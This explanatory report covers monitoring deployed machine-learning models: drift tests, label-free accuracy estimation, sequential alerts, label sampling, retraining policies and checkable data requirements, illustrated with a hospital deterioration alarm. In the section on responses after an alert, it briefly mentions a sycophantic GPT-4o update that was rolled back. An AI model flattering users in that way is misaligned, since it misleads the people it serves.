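These calculations treat each day's patients as a new sample. Many patients stay for several days, so one unusual group can trigger an alert every day it is there. Methods designed for repeated testing control some of these errors. In simulations, *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) found that repeated tests without a correction raised false alerts far more often than the intended 5%, while methods that accumulate deviations over time stayed close to that rate.

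Large samples cause a different problem, because they make real but harmless changes detectable. With 100,000 patients in each group, the limit for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test falls from 6.1 percentage points to 0.6. If ages follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 15 years, a rise of less than three months in the average age is enough to produce a gap of 0.6 points.

Rabanser and colleagues found a harmless difference between the training and test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Researchers had long treated the two sets as draws from one distribution, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The test on individual pixels gave p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected limit of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. In another collection, the old photos showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The tests correctly detected this change too,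 but the classifier was as accurate as before.

Engineers can avoid some of these alerts by testing whether a change exceeds a chosen size rather than whether there is any change. But the right size differs between features and between models. A rise of two beats per minute in the average pulse might matter a great deal to one model but not to another that barely uses the pulse.

### Large changes that do no harm

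The size of a change in the data is a poor predictor of its effect on accuracy. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a model that can tell tumour tissue from normal tissue by matching images with text descriptions. They used three of the five Camelyon17 hospitals as the reference and the other two, which had different scanners, as new sites. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new site.

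Both new sites differed greatly from the reference hospitals. MMD was about 25 times its normal variation within the reference hospitals. Measured by Mahalanobis distance, the change was about 130 times the normal variation at the first site and 270 times at the second. Yet the AUC fell by about 0.25 at the first site and rose slightly at the second. An engineer who ranked the sites by Mahalanobis distance would have investigated the wrong one first.

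The model's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy. Guan and Zhou measured how far its tumour probabilities were from 50% on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the site where the AUC dropped and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. However, the 40 batches came from only two sites and one model, so confidence and accuracy could have moved together at both sites by chance.

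### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods convert the model's confidence into an estimate of its accuracy. They work best if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all patients with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% deteriorate. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, describe a method that can estimate both of the hospital's requirements:

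1. Adjust the model's probabilities on old patients with known outcomes until they are calibrated.
2. Add up the probabilities of the new patients whom the alarm flags. The sum is the expected number of true alarms.
3. Add up the probabilities of the unflagged patients. This sum is the expected number of missed cases.
4. Calculate sensitivity and precision from the two sums.

Suppose the alarm flags 220 of 1,000 patients, and the average risk is 38.6% among those flagged and 1.9% among the other 780. The hospital should expect 85 true alarms and 15 missed cases, so it estimates a sensitivity of 85% and a precision of 39%. If next month's flagged patients have an average risk of 25%, the hospital can lower its precision estimate to 25% before it knows their outcomes.

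The estimates are right on average if the probabilities are calibrated for the new patients, but nobody can confirm that without knowing the patients' outcomes. Kivimäki and colleagues tested the method on eight real data sets in which conditions had changed. On seven, the estimated accuracy was within about six percentage points of the true accuracy. On the eighth, from an online tutoring system, the model's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6%, but the estimate stayed at about 90%, 31.6 points too high, because the model remained confident in its predictions.

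Even covariate shift can spoil calibration. Suppose half of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% are young and have a true risk of 20%, and the other half are old and have a true risk of 40%. If most patients are old after deployment, the average true risk of those with a predicted risk of 30% rises towards 40%.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this by reweighting the old patients and then repeating the calibration. They tested the correction on 959 combinations of models and US census data, in batches of 2,000 records, and expressed the errors in estimated accuracy as multiples of a batch's ordinary sampling error. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 1.62. The uncorrected method reduced this to 1.08 and the corrected one to 0.97. Chance alone would produce about 0.8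 if accuracy were stable, so little further improvement was possible. Three of the four researchers worked at NannyML, which makes monitoring software. They state that the method does not work under concept shift.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates a model's accuracy on unlabelled new data using average thresholded confidence, which does not need calibrated probabilities. The method uses labelled old examples to find the confidence threshold at which the share of examples below it equals the model's error rate. For example, if a model misclassifies 10% of old images, the threshold might be 0.8 because 10% of those images have a confidence below 0.8. If 25% of the new images are below 0.8, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The method assumes that the share of examples below the threshold still equals the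 error rate on new data.

On new versions of the ImageNet test, the threshold method's average error was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the average of the model's calibrated confidence. It was much less accurate when the new photos showed kinds of animals that were not in the training data, where its error was 11.4 points against 26.1. On the census data of Białek and colleagues, it was hardly better than assuming that accuracy had not changed (1.58 against 1.62). The threshold evidently carries over to new data only in some settings. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, likewise found that the best estimator varies greatly from case to case.

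A model's confidence is least reliable for inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023) therefore proposes counting inputs too far from the training data as errors, however confident the model is.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Engineers can also estimate a model's error rate on new inputs by training two copies of it on the same data with different random seeds and measuring how often the copies disagree.

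To see why this can work, imagine many such copies and a group of patients for whom 80% of the copies predict "case" and 20% "non-case". Two randomly chosen copies disagree on such a patient with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

Now suppose the votes are calibrated, so that 80% of these patients really are cases. A randomly chosen copy is wrong if it predicts "case" for a non-case (0.8 × 0.2) or "non-case" for a case (0.2 × 0.8), which also adds up to 32%.

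If none of these patients are cases, the copies still disagree 32% of the time, but a random copy is wrong 80% of the time. Copies that all rely on the same shortcut may not disagree at all when that shortcut fails. Garg and colleagues found average errors for this method of 5 to 6 percentage points on ImageNet but 17.9 points on Amazon reviews, where the model's average confidence was off by only 2.4 points.

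### A failure that leaves no trace

Suppose the hospital alarm scores each patient once, on admission. The hospital then starts giving some patients a new blood thinner after admission, and it causes dangerous bleeding in 45 of every 1,000 patients, none of whom the alarm had flagged. The admission records look exactly as they did before:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 85 | 85 |
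| Flagged non-cases | 135 | 135 |
| Unflagged cases | 15 | 60 |
| Unflagged non-cases | 765 | 720 |
| True sensitivity | 85% | 59% |
| Sensitivity estimated from calibrated confidence | 85% | 85% |

This is concept shift, because the risk for the same records has changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, MMD and the classifier that distinguishes old data from new all detect no shift, because the inputs have not changed. The model's scores have not changed either, so average thresholded confidence gives the same accuracy estimate as before, and two copies of the model disagree as often as they used to.

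A monitor that uses only the records and the model's outputs cannot detect the change, because it is equally likely to raise an alert before and after it. Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be known only if the assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine the risk for each input.

Concept shift often comes with some change in the inputs, which may cause a monitor to raise an alert. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that uncertainty-based monitors can track gradual changes but that the assumption they rely on fails when the change is abrupt.

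### One change with two possible causes

An alert is also hard to interpret if several causes could have produced it. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will not renew their subscriptions. If the recorded listening time falls, customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a program may have failed to match some customers with their listening records and filled in zeros. Those customers are as likely to stay as before, but the model receives false information about them.

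The researchers simulated both causes and tested two ways of estimating the model's F1. Reweighting assumes that customers with the same record are as likely to leave as before. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one and uses the old customer's outcome, on the assumption that only the recorded values have changed. The average errors were:

| Cause | Assuming no change in F1 | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
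|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed matching | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption about the cause was true, but when that assumption was false, the engineers would have done better to assume that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues therefore recommend recording how the software produced each input, for instance whether the matching succeeded. Engineers can then reproduce the fault on old customers with known outcomes, reweight those customers to resemble the current ones, and measure the model's performance on them. When the fault was missing data, this reduced the average error in the estimated F1 for the streaming service from 0.112 to 0.068. On a set of loans with the same type of fault, however, assuming no change in F1 gave a slightly smaller error (0.029 against 0.034). The researchers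 introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that engineers had identified all of them.

They then simulated 12 weeks of monitoring with five faults. In week 6, the matching failed for many customers, but repairing it would have improved the model very little. A change in how the software recorded payment methods did more damage. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show it. The fall also appeared in the data without the faults, so they did not cause it. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Outcomes take 37 days to arrive in this case, so the service would have learned of the fall more than five weeks later.

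### What the hospital can rely on

By monitoring inputs and outputs, the hospital can reliably detect problems in the inputs and outputs themselves. If the laboratory renames the lactate field, a count of missing values will show the problem on the first day. If the hospital requires that the alarm flag no more than 25% of patients, it can check this exactly, without knowing patients' outcomes or running statistical tests.

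An estimated sensitivity of 85% should be reported with its assumption that patients with the same risk score deteriorate as often as they did in the test. A doctor who knows about the new blood thinner could then challenge that assumption. If there has been no alert for a month, the hospital knows that its patients' records look much as they did before. To learn whether the alarm still catches 80% of cases, the hospital needs to know some of those patients' outcomes.

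## How can a requirement be checked during use, and what should follow an alert?

Comparing predictions with known outcomes is the main way to monitor performance, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review. But outcomes are known for only a few cases and arrive late. A hospital, for example, may know them only for the patients its alarm flagged.

### How many outcomes the hospital needs

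Suppose the alarm's sensitivity has fallen from 85% to 75%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing, and at most a 5% chance of a false alert if nothing has changed. The number of cases it needs is

n = ((1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.10)² ≈ 91,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. If 5% of patients are cases, the hospital has to learn the outcomes of about 1,820 randomly chosen patients to find 91 cases. A fall of five points instead of ten takes about 340 cases, or 6,800 patients. (Both figures treat the original 85% as exactly known.)

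If staff can review 50 patients a day, 1,820 reviews take 36 days. If a patient counts as a non-case only after a week without deteriorating, the full check takes about six weeks. In that time, an alarm that scores 900 patients a day would miss about 190 more cases than before.

The delay can also distort the figures. Staff record a deterioration on the day it happens, but can record that a patient did not deteriorate only after a week. Among yesterday's flagged patients, everyone with a known outcome has therefore deteriorated, and precision appears to be 100%. The hospital should count only patients flagged at least a week ago. Treatment prompted by the alarm can also reduce the number of recorded cases by preventing deterioration, but the calculations here ignore that effect.

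### Missed cases are among the unflagged patients

The hospital can learn the outcomes of flagged patients with almost no extra work, because a nurse checks these patients anyway. These outcomes are enough to calculate the alarm's precision, but they don't show how many cases it missed. The new blood thinner lowered sensitivity from 85% to 59%, but precision did not change. Both before and after, 85 of the 220 flagged patients were cases, so the hospital could have checked every alert for a year without noticing the drop in sensitivity.

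Usually staff also learn the outcomes of a few unflagged patients, and this can make the figures look better than they are. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a cancer scan followed by a biopsy, which most patients with a normal scan never have:

| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Cancers expected if everyone had a biopsy |
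|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so each cancer found in that group represents ten cancers. Correcting for which patients had a biopsy lowers the sensitivity to 67 of 117, or 57%.

The correction depends on very few patients. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also recalculated a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

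The hospital alarm has the same problem. At the original case rate, 15 of every 780 unflagged patients are cases, so a random sample of 200 contains about four cases. About one sample in ten would contain seven or more by chance, and the hospital would then estimate a sensitivity of 76% or lower. About as many samples would contain at most one, giving an estimate of 96% or higher.

The correction also assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors biopsied the patients with normal scans who worried them most, cancer would be more common among those 40 patients than among the other 360, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. Choosing patients with normal scans at random for biopsy avoids this.

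### Choosing whom to check

Random selection can give some patients a higher chance of being checked than others. Suppose 200 of the 780 unflagged patients have scores just below the threshold and account for 12 of the 15 missed cases. The hospital could check 100 patients from this group and 100 from the other 580. Each missed case found in the first group then counts as 2, and each one found in the second as 5.8. The estimate is still right on average, and its typical error falls from 7.6 to 6.3 missed cases per 1,000 patients. An ordinary random sample would need about 290 patients to be as precise.

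In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide the examples into groups, then pick likely errors more often within each group and give them correspondingly less weight. With 50 labels, this method estimated a model's error rate on a set of breast cancer records as precisely as random selection would have with 65% more labels. Random selection would have needed 42% more labels on a set of loans and almost 800% more on images of handwritten digits.

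Forming groups first protects against a poor guess about where the errors are. Picking likely errors without groups did slightly worse than random selection on the breast cancer records, but better than the combined method on another set of digits.

The gain depends on whether the missed cases are where the hospital expects them. If the blood thinner harms patients with very low scores, the hospital will check few of them, and each case it finds will count as many cases in the estimate. The estimate will then vary widely from one sample to the next, but it will not be systematically wrong as long as every patient has some chance of being selected.

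### Testing after every new case

Repeated tests of outcomes produce extra false alerts, just as repeated tests for changed data do. If the hospital adds each new case to all the earlier ones and tests again at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alert approaches 100% as testing continues. This happens because the measured miss rate fluctuates around the true rate and eventually crosses a limit calculated for a single test.

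A confidence sequence solves this problem. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value at one chosen moment. A 95% confidence sequence adds an interval after each new case, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value.

A betting game shows how this is possible. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this approach to monitor models. The hospital's requirement allows the alarm to miss at most 20% of cases. The hospital starts with one imaginary euro and bets on each new case that the alarm will miss it. It multiplies its money by 1.4 if the alarm misses the case and by 0.9 if it doesn't. At a miss rate of exactly 20%, the average factor is

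0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1,

so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one euro into 20 is at most one in 20. The hospital can therefore look after every case and raise an alert at 20 euros, and its chance of ever raising a false alert is at most 5%.

If the true miss rate is 35%, the money grows by about 5% per case and reaches 20 euros after roughly 60 cases. At 25%, it takes nearly 600 cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds a similar relation for another method, whose expected delay is shorter when the model's loss increases more.

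To get a lower bound on the miss rate, the hospital plays the same game against every possible rate, not just 20%. The bound is the lowest rate against which it has not yet reached 20 euros. At any given moment this bound is looser than an ordinary one, because it has to remain valid whenever the hospital chooses to look.

### An alert when performance is clearly worse

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turn these bounds into a rule for alerts. Their monitor ignores changes in the data that do no harm and raises an alert when

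L_t > U_0 + tolerance.

U_0 is an upper bound on the model's risk in the original test, and L_t is a lower bound on its risk in use after t labelled examples. The tolerance is the increase in risk that the hospital will accept. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alert is at most 5%. The rule requires independent examples and a loss with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a missed case and 0 for a caught one. It allows the distribution of the data to keep changing.

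The hospital's alert threshold depends heavily on the size of the original test. The alarm missed 15 of 100 test cases, so the upper bound on its original miss rate is 23.5%. With a tolerance of five points, the monitor raises an alert only once it is clear that the alarm misses more than 28.5% of cases. Sensitivity would then be below 71.5%, well short of the required 80%. If the original test had included 400 cases with the same miss rate, the threshold would be 23.9%, still above the 20% that the requirement allows.

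Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the rule also works with a fixed limit. The hospital should use its requirement as the limit and raise an alert when the lower bound on the miss rate exceeds 20%. To show that the requirement is met, it needs an upper bound on the miss rate below 20%. The absence of an alert isn't enough, because the hospital may have too few cases.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and set the tolerance at ten percentage points. They then blurred the images, drew zigzags over them or shifted the digits. Only the shift consistently triggered the alert, because it reduced the network's accuracy the most, even though the shifted digits look the least damaged to a person.

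When conditions keep changing, the rule tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so it can be slow to react. Suppose the alarm misses 15% of its first 900 cases and 25% from then on. The average miss rate reaches 20% only after another 900 cases, and the lower bound reaches it even later. The betting game with fixed factors has a similar weakness, because the hospital loses nearly all its money while the alarm performs well.

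Starting a new test at regular intervals helps. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a test at every new example and raises an alert when any test does, but its guarantee is weaker. If each test has a false-alert rate of 5%, the average time to a false alert is only guaranteed to be at least 20 examples. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000, each test needs a rate of 0.01%.

### Adding labels made by another model

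True labels are scarce, so a hospital might use a second model to predict the missing ones. That model will make mistakes, but a small set of true labels can correct for them on average. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds such a correction to Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule.

Suppose the second model labels 1,000 patients, and by its labels the alarm is wrong about 12% of them. Staff establish the outcomes of another 100 patients, and the alarm is wrong about 18. By the second model's labels it would be wrong about only 14 of those 100, so these labels understate the error rate by four points. The corrected estimate is

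12% + (18% − 14%) = 16%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, because any bias appears in both the first term and the correction and cancels out. A good second model makes the estimate more precise. If judging the alarm by the model-made label instead of the true one changes the result for only six of the 100 patients, the typical error is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.8 when using the 100 true labels alone. Zhang and colleagues also multiply the model-made terms by a factor η, which they reduce when the second model has recently been uninformative.

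The chance of ever raising a false alert stays below the chosen level, however inaccurate the second model is. But the method needs some true labels in every round, and the labelled patients must come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. A hospital that determines outcomes only for flagged patients would violate this condition.

In the experiments, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled examples at each step:

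| Task | Limit crossed at step | Alert with both kinds of label | Alert with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | 600 | about 760 | about 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | 280 | about 500 | about 530 |

The delay was about 20% shorter for the images and 12% shorter for the language model. A monitor that used no true labels never raised an alert about the images. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alert for the language model came around step 450, so a better source of labels saved much more time.

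These gains are modest, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alert in most of the experiments. A hospital that accepts only a 5% chance would have to wait longer for an alert. Adding model-made labels can even delay the alert, because the corrected estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so its bounds must allow for a wider range. A poor second model may not reduce the random error enough to make up for this.

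### What practitioners say is missing

The methods above assume that an organisation has labels and has settled on a limit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined how far practice is from these assumptions in NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). NIST staff reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with people from government, industry, universities and civil society. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. NIST reports over 250 participants, although the attendances it lists add up to 216.

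Participants said they lacked high-quality data sets of correct answers to measure performance against. They asked whether anyone had established a baseline before deployment, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. They also didn't know how to tell when a model had become stale. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another said there was no clear plan for what to do after detecting an anomaly.

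Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how common each problem is. Their report focuses on generative AI, such as language models, but its point about the lack of labels relies partly on *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which deliberately excludes generative models. Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring is unsolved even for models that predict a diagnosis or a risk, where a right answer exists. They cite a review that found a plan for monitoring after deployment in only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

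Setting a baseline and a threshold before deployment takes little work. The hospital's baseline is the 85% from the original test, and its threshold is the required 80%. Labelling cases takes continuing work, which the hospital could plan for in advance using the calculation that gave 91 cases.

### After the alert

An alert that sensitivity is below 80% doesn't reveal the cause, and the right response depends on it:

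| Response | When it suits the hospital alarm | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | After every alert | Patients remain at risk while staff look for the cause |
| Fall back to a person or a simpler rule | The cause is unknown and missed cases do serious harm | The replacement may catch fewer cases than the faulty alarm |
| Roll back to the previous version | The trouble began with an update | The old version may not suit today's patients |
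| Recalibrate the probabilities or move the threshold | The alarm still ranks patients well | No threshold may meet both requirements |
| Retrain | Records now mean something different, and enough new outcomes are known | The new model may break another requirement |

Investigation should start with quick checks, such as counting missing values, which would reveal a renamed lactate field. Correcting the name repairs the alarm the same day. If the hospital retrained the model first, the new model would learn from records without lactate and ignore it even after someone corrected the name.

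Switching off the alarm may be less safe than leaving it on. If the alarm's sensitivity is still 75% and nurses using a simple rule for pulse and blood pressure catch 70% of cases, the hospital would miss more patients by switching to the rule. The hospital can compare the two in advance by applying the rule to the original test patients. A human fallback also needs enough staff who are paying attention, unlike the operator of Uber's test car, who was looking at her phone.

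A rollback is quick if the hospital has kept the previous version, and it is the natural response to a faulty update like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. But a rollback doesn't help when the patients have changed. In the drift matrix, the alarm trained up to 2023 caught only 78% of cases in 2025, so going back to it would break the requirement again.

Recalibration normally doesn't change the ranking of patients, so it needs far fewer outcomes than retraining. But if no threshold meets both requirements, as could happen when the share of cases fell to 5%, the hospital needs a better model or must accept lower precision.

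### How retraining can break a requirement

Retraining usually aims to reduce the overall error, which may not be what the requirements are about. Suppose the hospital retrains its alarm and keeps the old threshold:

| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 76% |
| Specificity | 85% | 95% |
| Precision | 39% | 63% |
| Overall error | 15% | 6.9% |

The new model makes fewer than half as many errors as the old one but no longer catches 80% of cases. Its scores are lower on average, so fewer cases reach the old threshold. The hospital may be able to fix this by choosing a new threshold on validation data. But a process that automatically installs any model with a lower error rate would have put the failing version into use on the ward.

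The hospital also needs to test whether the new model meets the requirement. If the model's measured sensitivity is 85%, the hospital again needs about 260 test cases, which at the original case rate means keeping 2,600 recent patients out of training. Any requirement for a subgroup, such as dialysis patients, needs a separate check.

### When to retrain

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares retraining a model every year with retraining it only when certain conditions are met. The study used 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. The researchers trained a model on loans from before 2010 to predict which borrowers would default, then tested four policies on each of the following nine years.

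Their selective policy first measures how much the inputs have changed. If the change is small, it does nothing. If the change is moderate, it recalibrates the model, provided that the probabilities have become inaccurate. If the change is large, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if performance has fallen below a limit. The researchers assigned a cost of five units to each retraining and one to each recalibration. The table gives the average AUC and the average calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual default rates:

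| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model unchanged | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Selective policy | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

The selective policy cut the cost by 73%, from 45 units to 12, but its AUC was 0.020 lower than with yearly retraining. Yearly retraining had raised the AUC by 0.053 compared with leaving the model unchanged, so the selective policy achieved only 62% of that gain. Its calibration error was also higher than with either yearly policy, which matters to a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk.

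The size of the saving depends on the assumed costs. The selective policy's one retraining and two recalibrations account for seven units. The other five are probably for the initial training, which the researchers did not count for the unchanged model, although it needed that training too. They also chose the policy's limits using the same nine years they tested it on, so it would probably do less well in a tenth year. And they assumed that each year's defaults were known by the end of the year, whereas a real lender learns of many defaults later.

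Rahman and Tabassum also wanted performance to be steady, because a lender may need fresh approval for its cut-offs whenever the scores shift. They measured how much the AUC and the calibration error changed from one year to the next. The selective policy had the smallest average change (0.029, against 0.031 for yearly retraining), but with only nine years of data, the difference could easily be due to chance. Yearly recalibration had the largest change, at 0.042. They suggest that each correction partly fitted the random variation of a single year.

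The selective policy does nothing when the inputs have barely changed, even if known outcomes show that performance has collapsed. The loan data may not have exposed this weakness. For example, the policy would have left the hospital alarm running after the blood thinner came into use. A hospital with a requirement on sensitivity should investigate whenever measured sensitivity falls below the required level, whether or not the inputs have changed.

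## How can requirements on data and monitoring be written so that they can be checked?

A hospital can act on a drop below the required sensitivity only if someone has written down what that sensitivity is, which patients it applies to and how to measure it. People who build machine-learning systems report that such requirements are hard to write, especially for data and monitors.

### What practitioners report

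One of four data scientists whom Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* said that customers don't understand the usual measures and recommended lift, which compares a model with random choice. If 15% of a population are women between 20 and 40, and 60% of the people a model picks belong to this group, the lift is 60 / 15 = 4. Lift is easy to explain, but it can rise even when a model fails a requirement. The hospital alarm has a lift of 3.9 when 10% of patients are cases. When only 5% are, its lift rises to 4.6, but it then fails its precision requirement.

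The same data scientist doubted that anyone can set requirements on data ("You could try, but it won't help"), because a team has to make the most of the data it gets. But they also described models that did well in development and were useless in practice. The client had used the training records to monitor the employees who entered them, so the employees entered whatever the incentive scheme rewarded. A requirement on how people collect the data would have given the team a reason to reject those records, though no requirement could have repaired them.

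In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on systems whose failure could do serious harm, mostly in driving and telecommunications. They found 17 challenges and sorted them into six groups: opaque models, unclear conditions for monitors, missing guidelines for selecting data, the computing power that monitors use, unclear operating conditions and unsuitable safety standards.

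Six of the ten said they lacked requirements on the variety of data or a criterion for when the data are complete. One recalled an agreement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Five had trouble choosing measures and limits for monitors, for instance because nobody knew how a model's confidence score related to whether it was right. One could not examine a model's inner workings because the supplier kept them secret.

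Quality requirements cause similar trouble. Habibullah and Horkoff interviewed ten engineers and researchers for *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (2021). According to Alenezi's *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), work by Habibullah and colleagues shows that qualities such as fairness lack agreed definitions and scales, and that engineers often have to define them for the data instead of the code.

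In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) asked 30 practitioners for the five most common problems with models in use. Nineteen chose silent failures, in which a model gives wrong answers without an error message. Of the 30, 19 said they learn of faults from users, and 16 said they learn of them from monitoring tools.

Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *It Comes in Notebooks*, interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe. One has an alert for when an insurer's system automatically approves fewer claims than usual. Another works with client data so sensitive that the company is not allowed to store any of it, so they must rely on user complaints. A third recalled an altered database query that could have caused "close to millions of euros in damages" without stopping any program. That company added automatic alerts afterwards.

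These studies can't show how common a problem is. The interviewers looked for people who were varied or easy to reach, and Heyn and colleagues relied on company contacts to suggest interviewees. Even if Abdelkader and colleagues had drawn their 30 respondents at random, 19 of 30 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 44% to 80%. Three respondents had never deployed a system. Opinions also depend on the question. When asked in general terms, 13 of the 30 agreed that checking a model's inputs was essential, while 21 agreed that such a check was effective after they had seen an example.

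### From operating conditions to data requirements

"Varying weather" becomes checkable once somebody lists the weather. Engineers of automated vehicles call such a list an operational design domain. It sets out the roads, speeds, traffic and weather for which they design the system. A hospital can do the same for its wards, patients, seasons and equipment. Each condition then leads to a requirement on the data, a test before release and a monitor afterwards:

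| Operating condition | Data requirement | Test before release | Monitor in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm runs all year | Records from every month | Sensitivity in winter and in summer | Outcomes of randomly chosen patients |
| Some patients are on dialysis | At least 40 dialysis patients who deteriorated | Sensitivity for dialysis patients | Outcomes of dialysis patients |
| The laboratory reports lactate in one field and one unit | The same field and unit in old and live records | Delete the field and see whether the alarm stops with an error | Share of missing or impossible values |
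| At least 7% of patients are cases | Test data with the real share of cases | Precision at that share | Share of cases among randomly chosen patients |

The team can also use the list to define variety and completeness. Variety is the range of listed conditions that the data cover, and the data are complete when each listed condition has enough examples. Both definitions depend on the list, so if the team leaves dialysis patients off it, the data can count as complete without including any.

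Reading the table from right to left is also useful because it shows whether each monitor leads back to a condition. If one doesn't, nobody can tell from its alerts which requirement is in danger. The hospital also needs a monitor for each condition, or it will assume once that the condition holds and never check again.

### AMLAS and an emergency brake

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method from the University of York, divides this work into six stages. The result is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

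Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied the method to SMIRK, a system that brakes when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a model looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second model, which the developers call a safety cage, compresses that part of the image and tries to rebuild it. The second model is bad at rebuilding things unlike its training images, so SMIRK doesn't brake if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original.

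The six stages went as follows:

1. **Scope.** The team described the system and its operating conditions: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else.
2. **Requirements for the model.** The team turned the hazards into numbers. Within 50 metres, for example, the model may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images.
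3. **Data.** The team wrote data requirements and generated separate images for development, internal tests and verification. Each set shows different pedestrians.
4. **Training.** Developers trained the model and tested it on the internal test images.
5. **Verification.** Engineers who had taken no part in developing the model tested it on the verification images.
6. **Deployment.** The team put the model into the complete system, tested that in simulated drives and recorded the errors that users should expect.

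A bad result at any stage can send a team back to an earlier one, even to the requirements.

The data requirements follow four properties that Ashmore and colleagues proposed: data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Some examples are:

| Property | Data requirement | How the developers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Images with pedestrians show exactly one | They reviewed the scripts that generate the images |
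| Complete | Pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 metres | They plotted the distances |
| Complete | Pedestrians move at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h | They plotted the shapes of the boxes drawn around pedestrians |
| Balanced | The data represent each class well enough to ensure fairness with respect to gender | They compared the data with Swedish accident figures |
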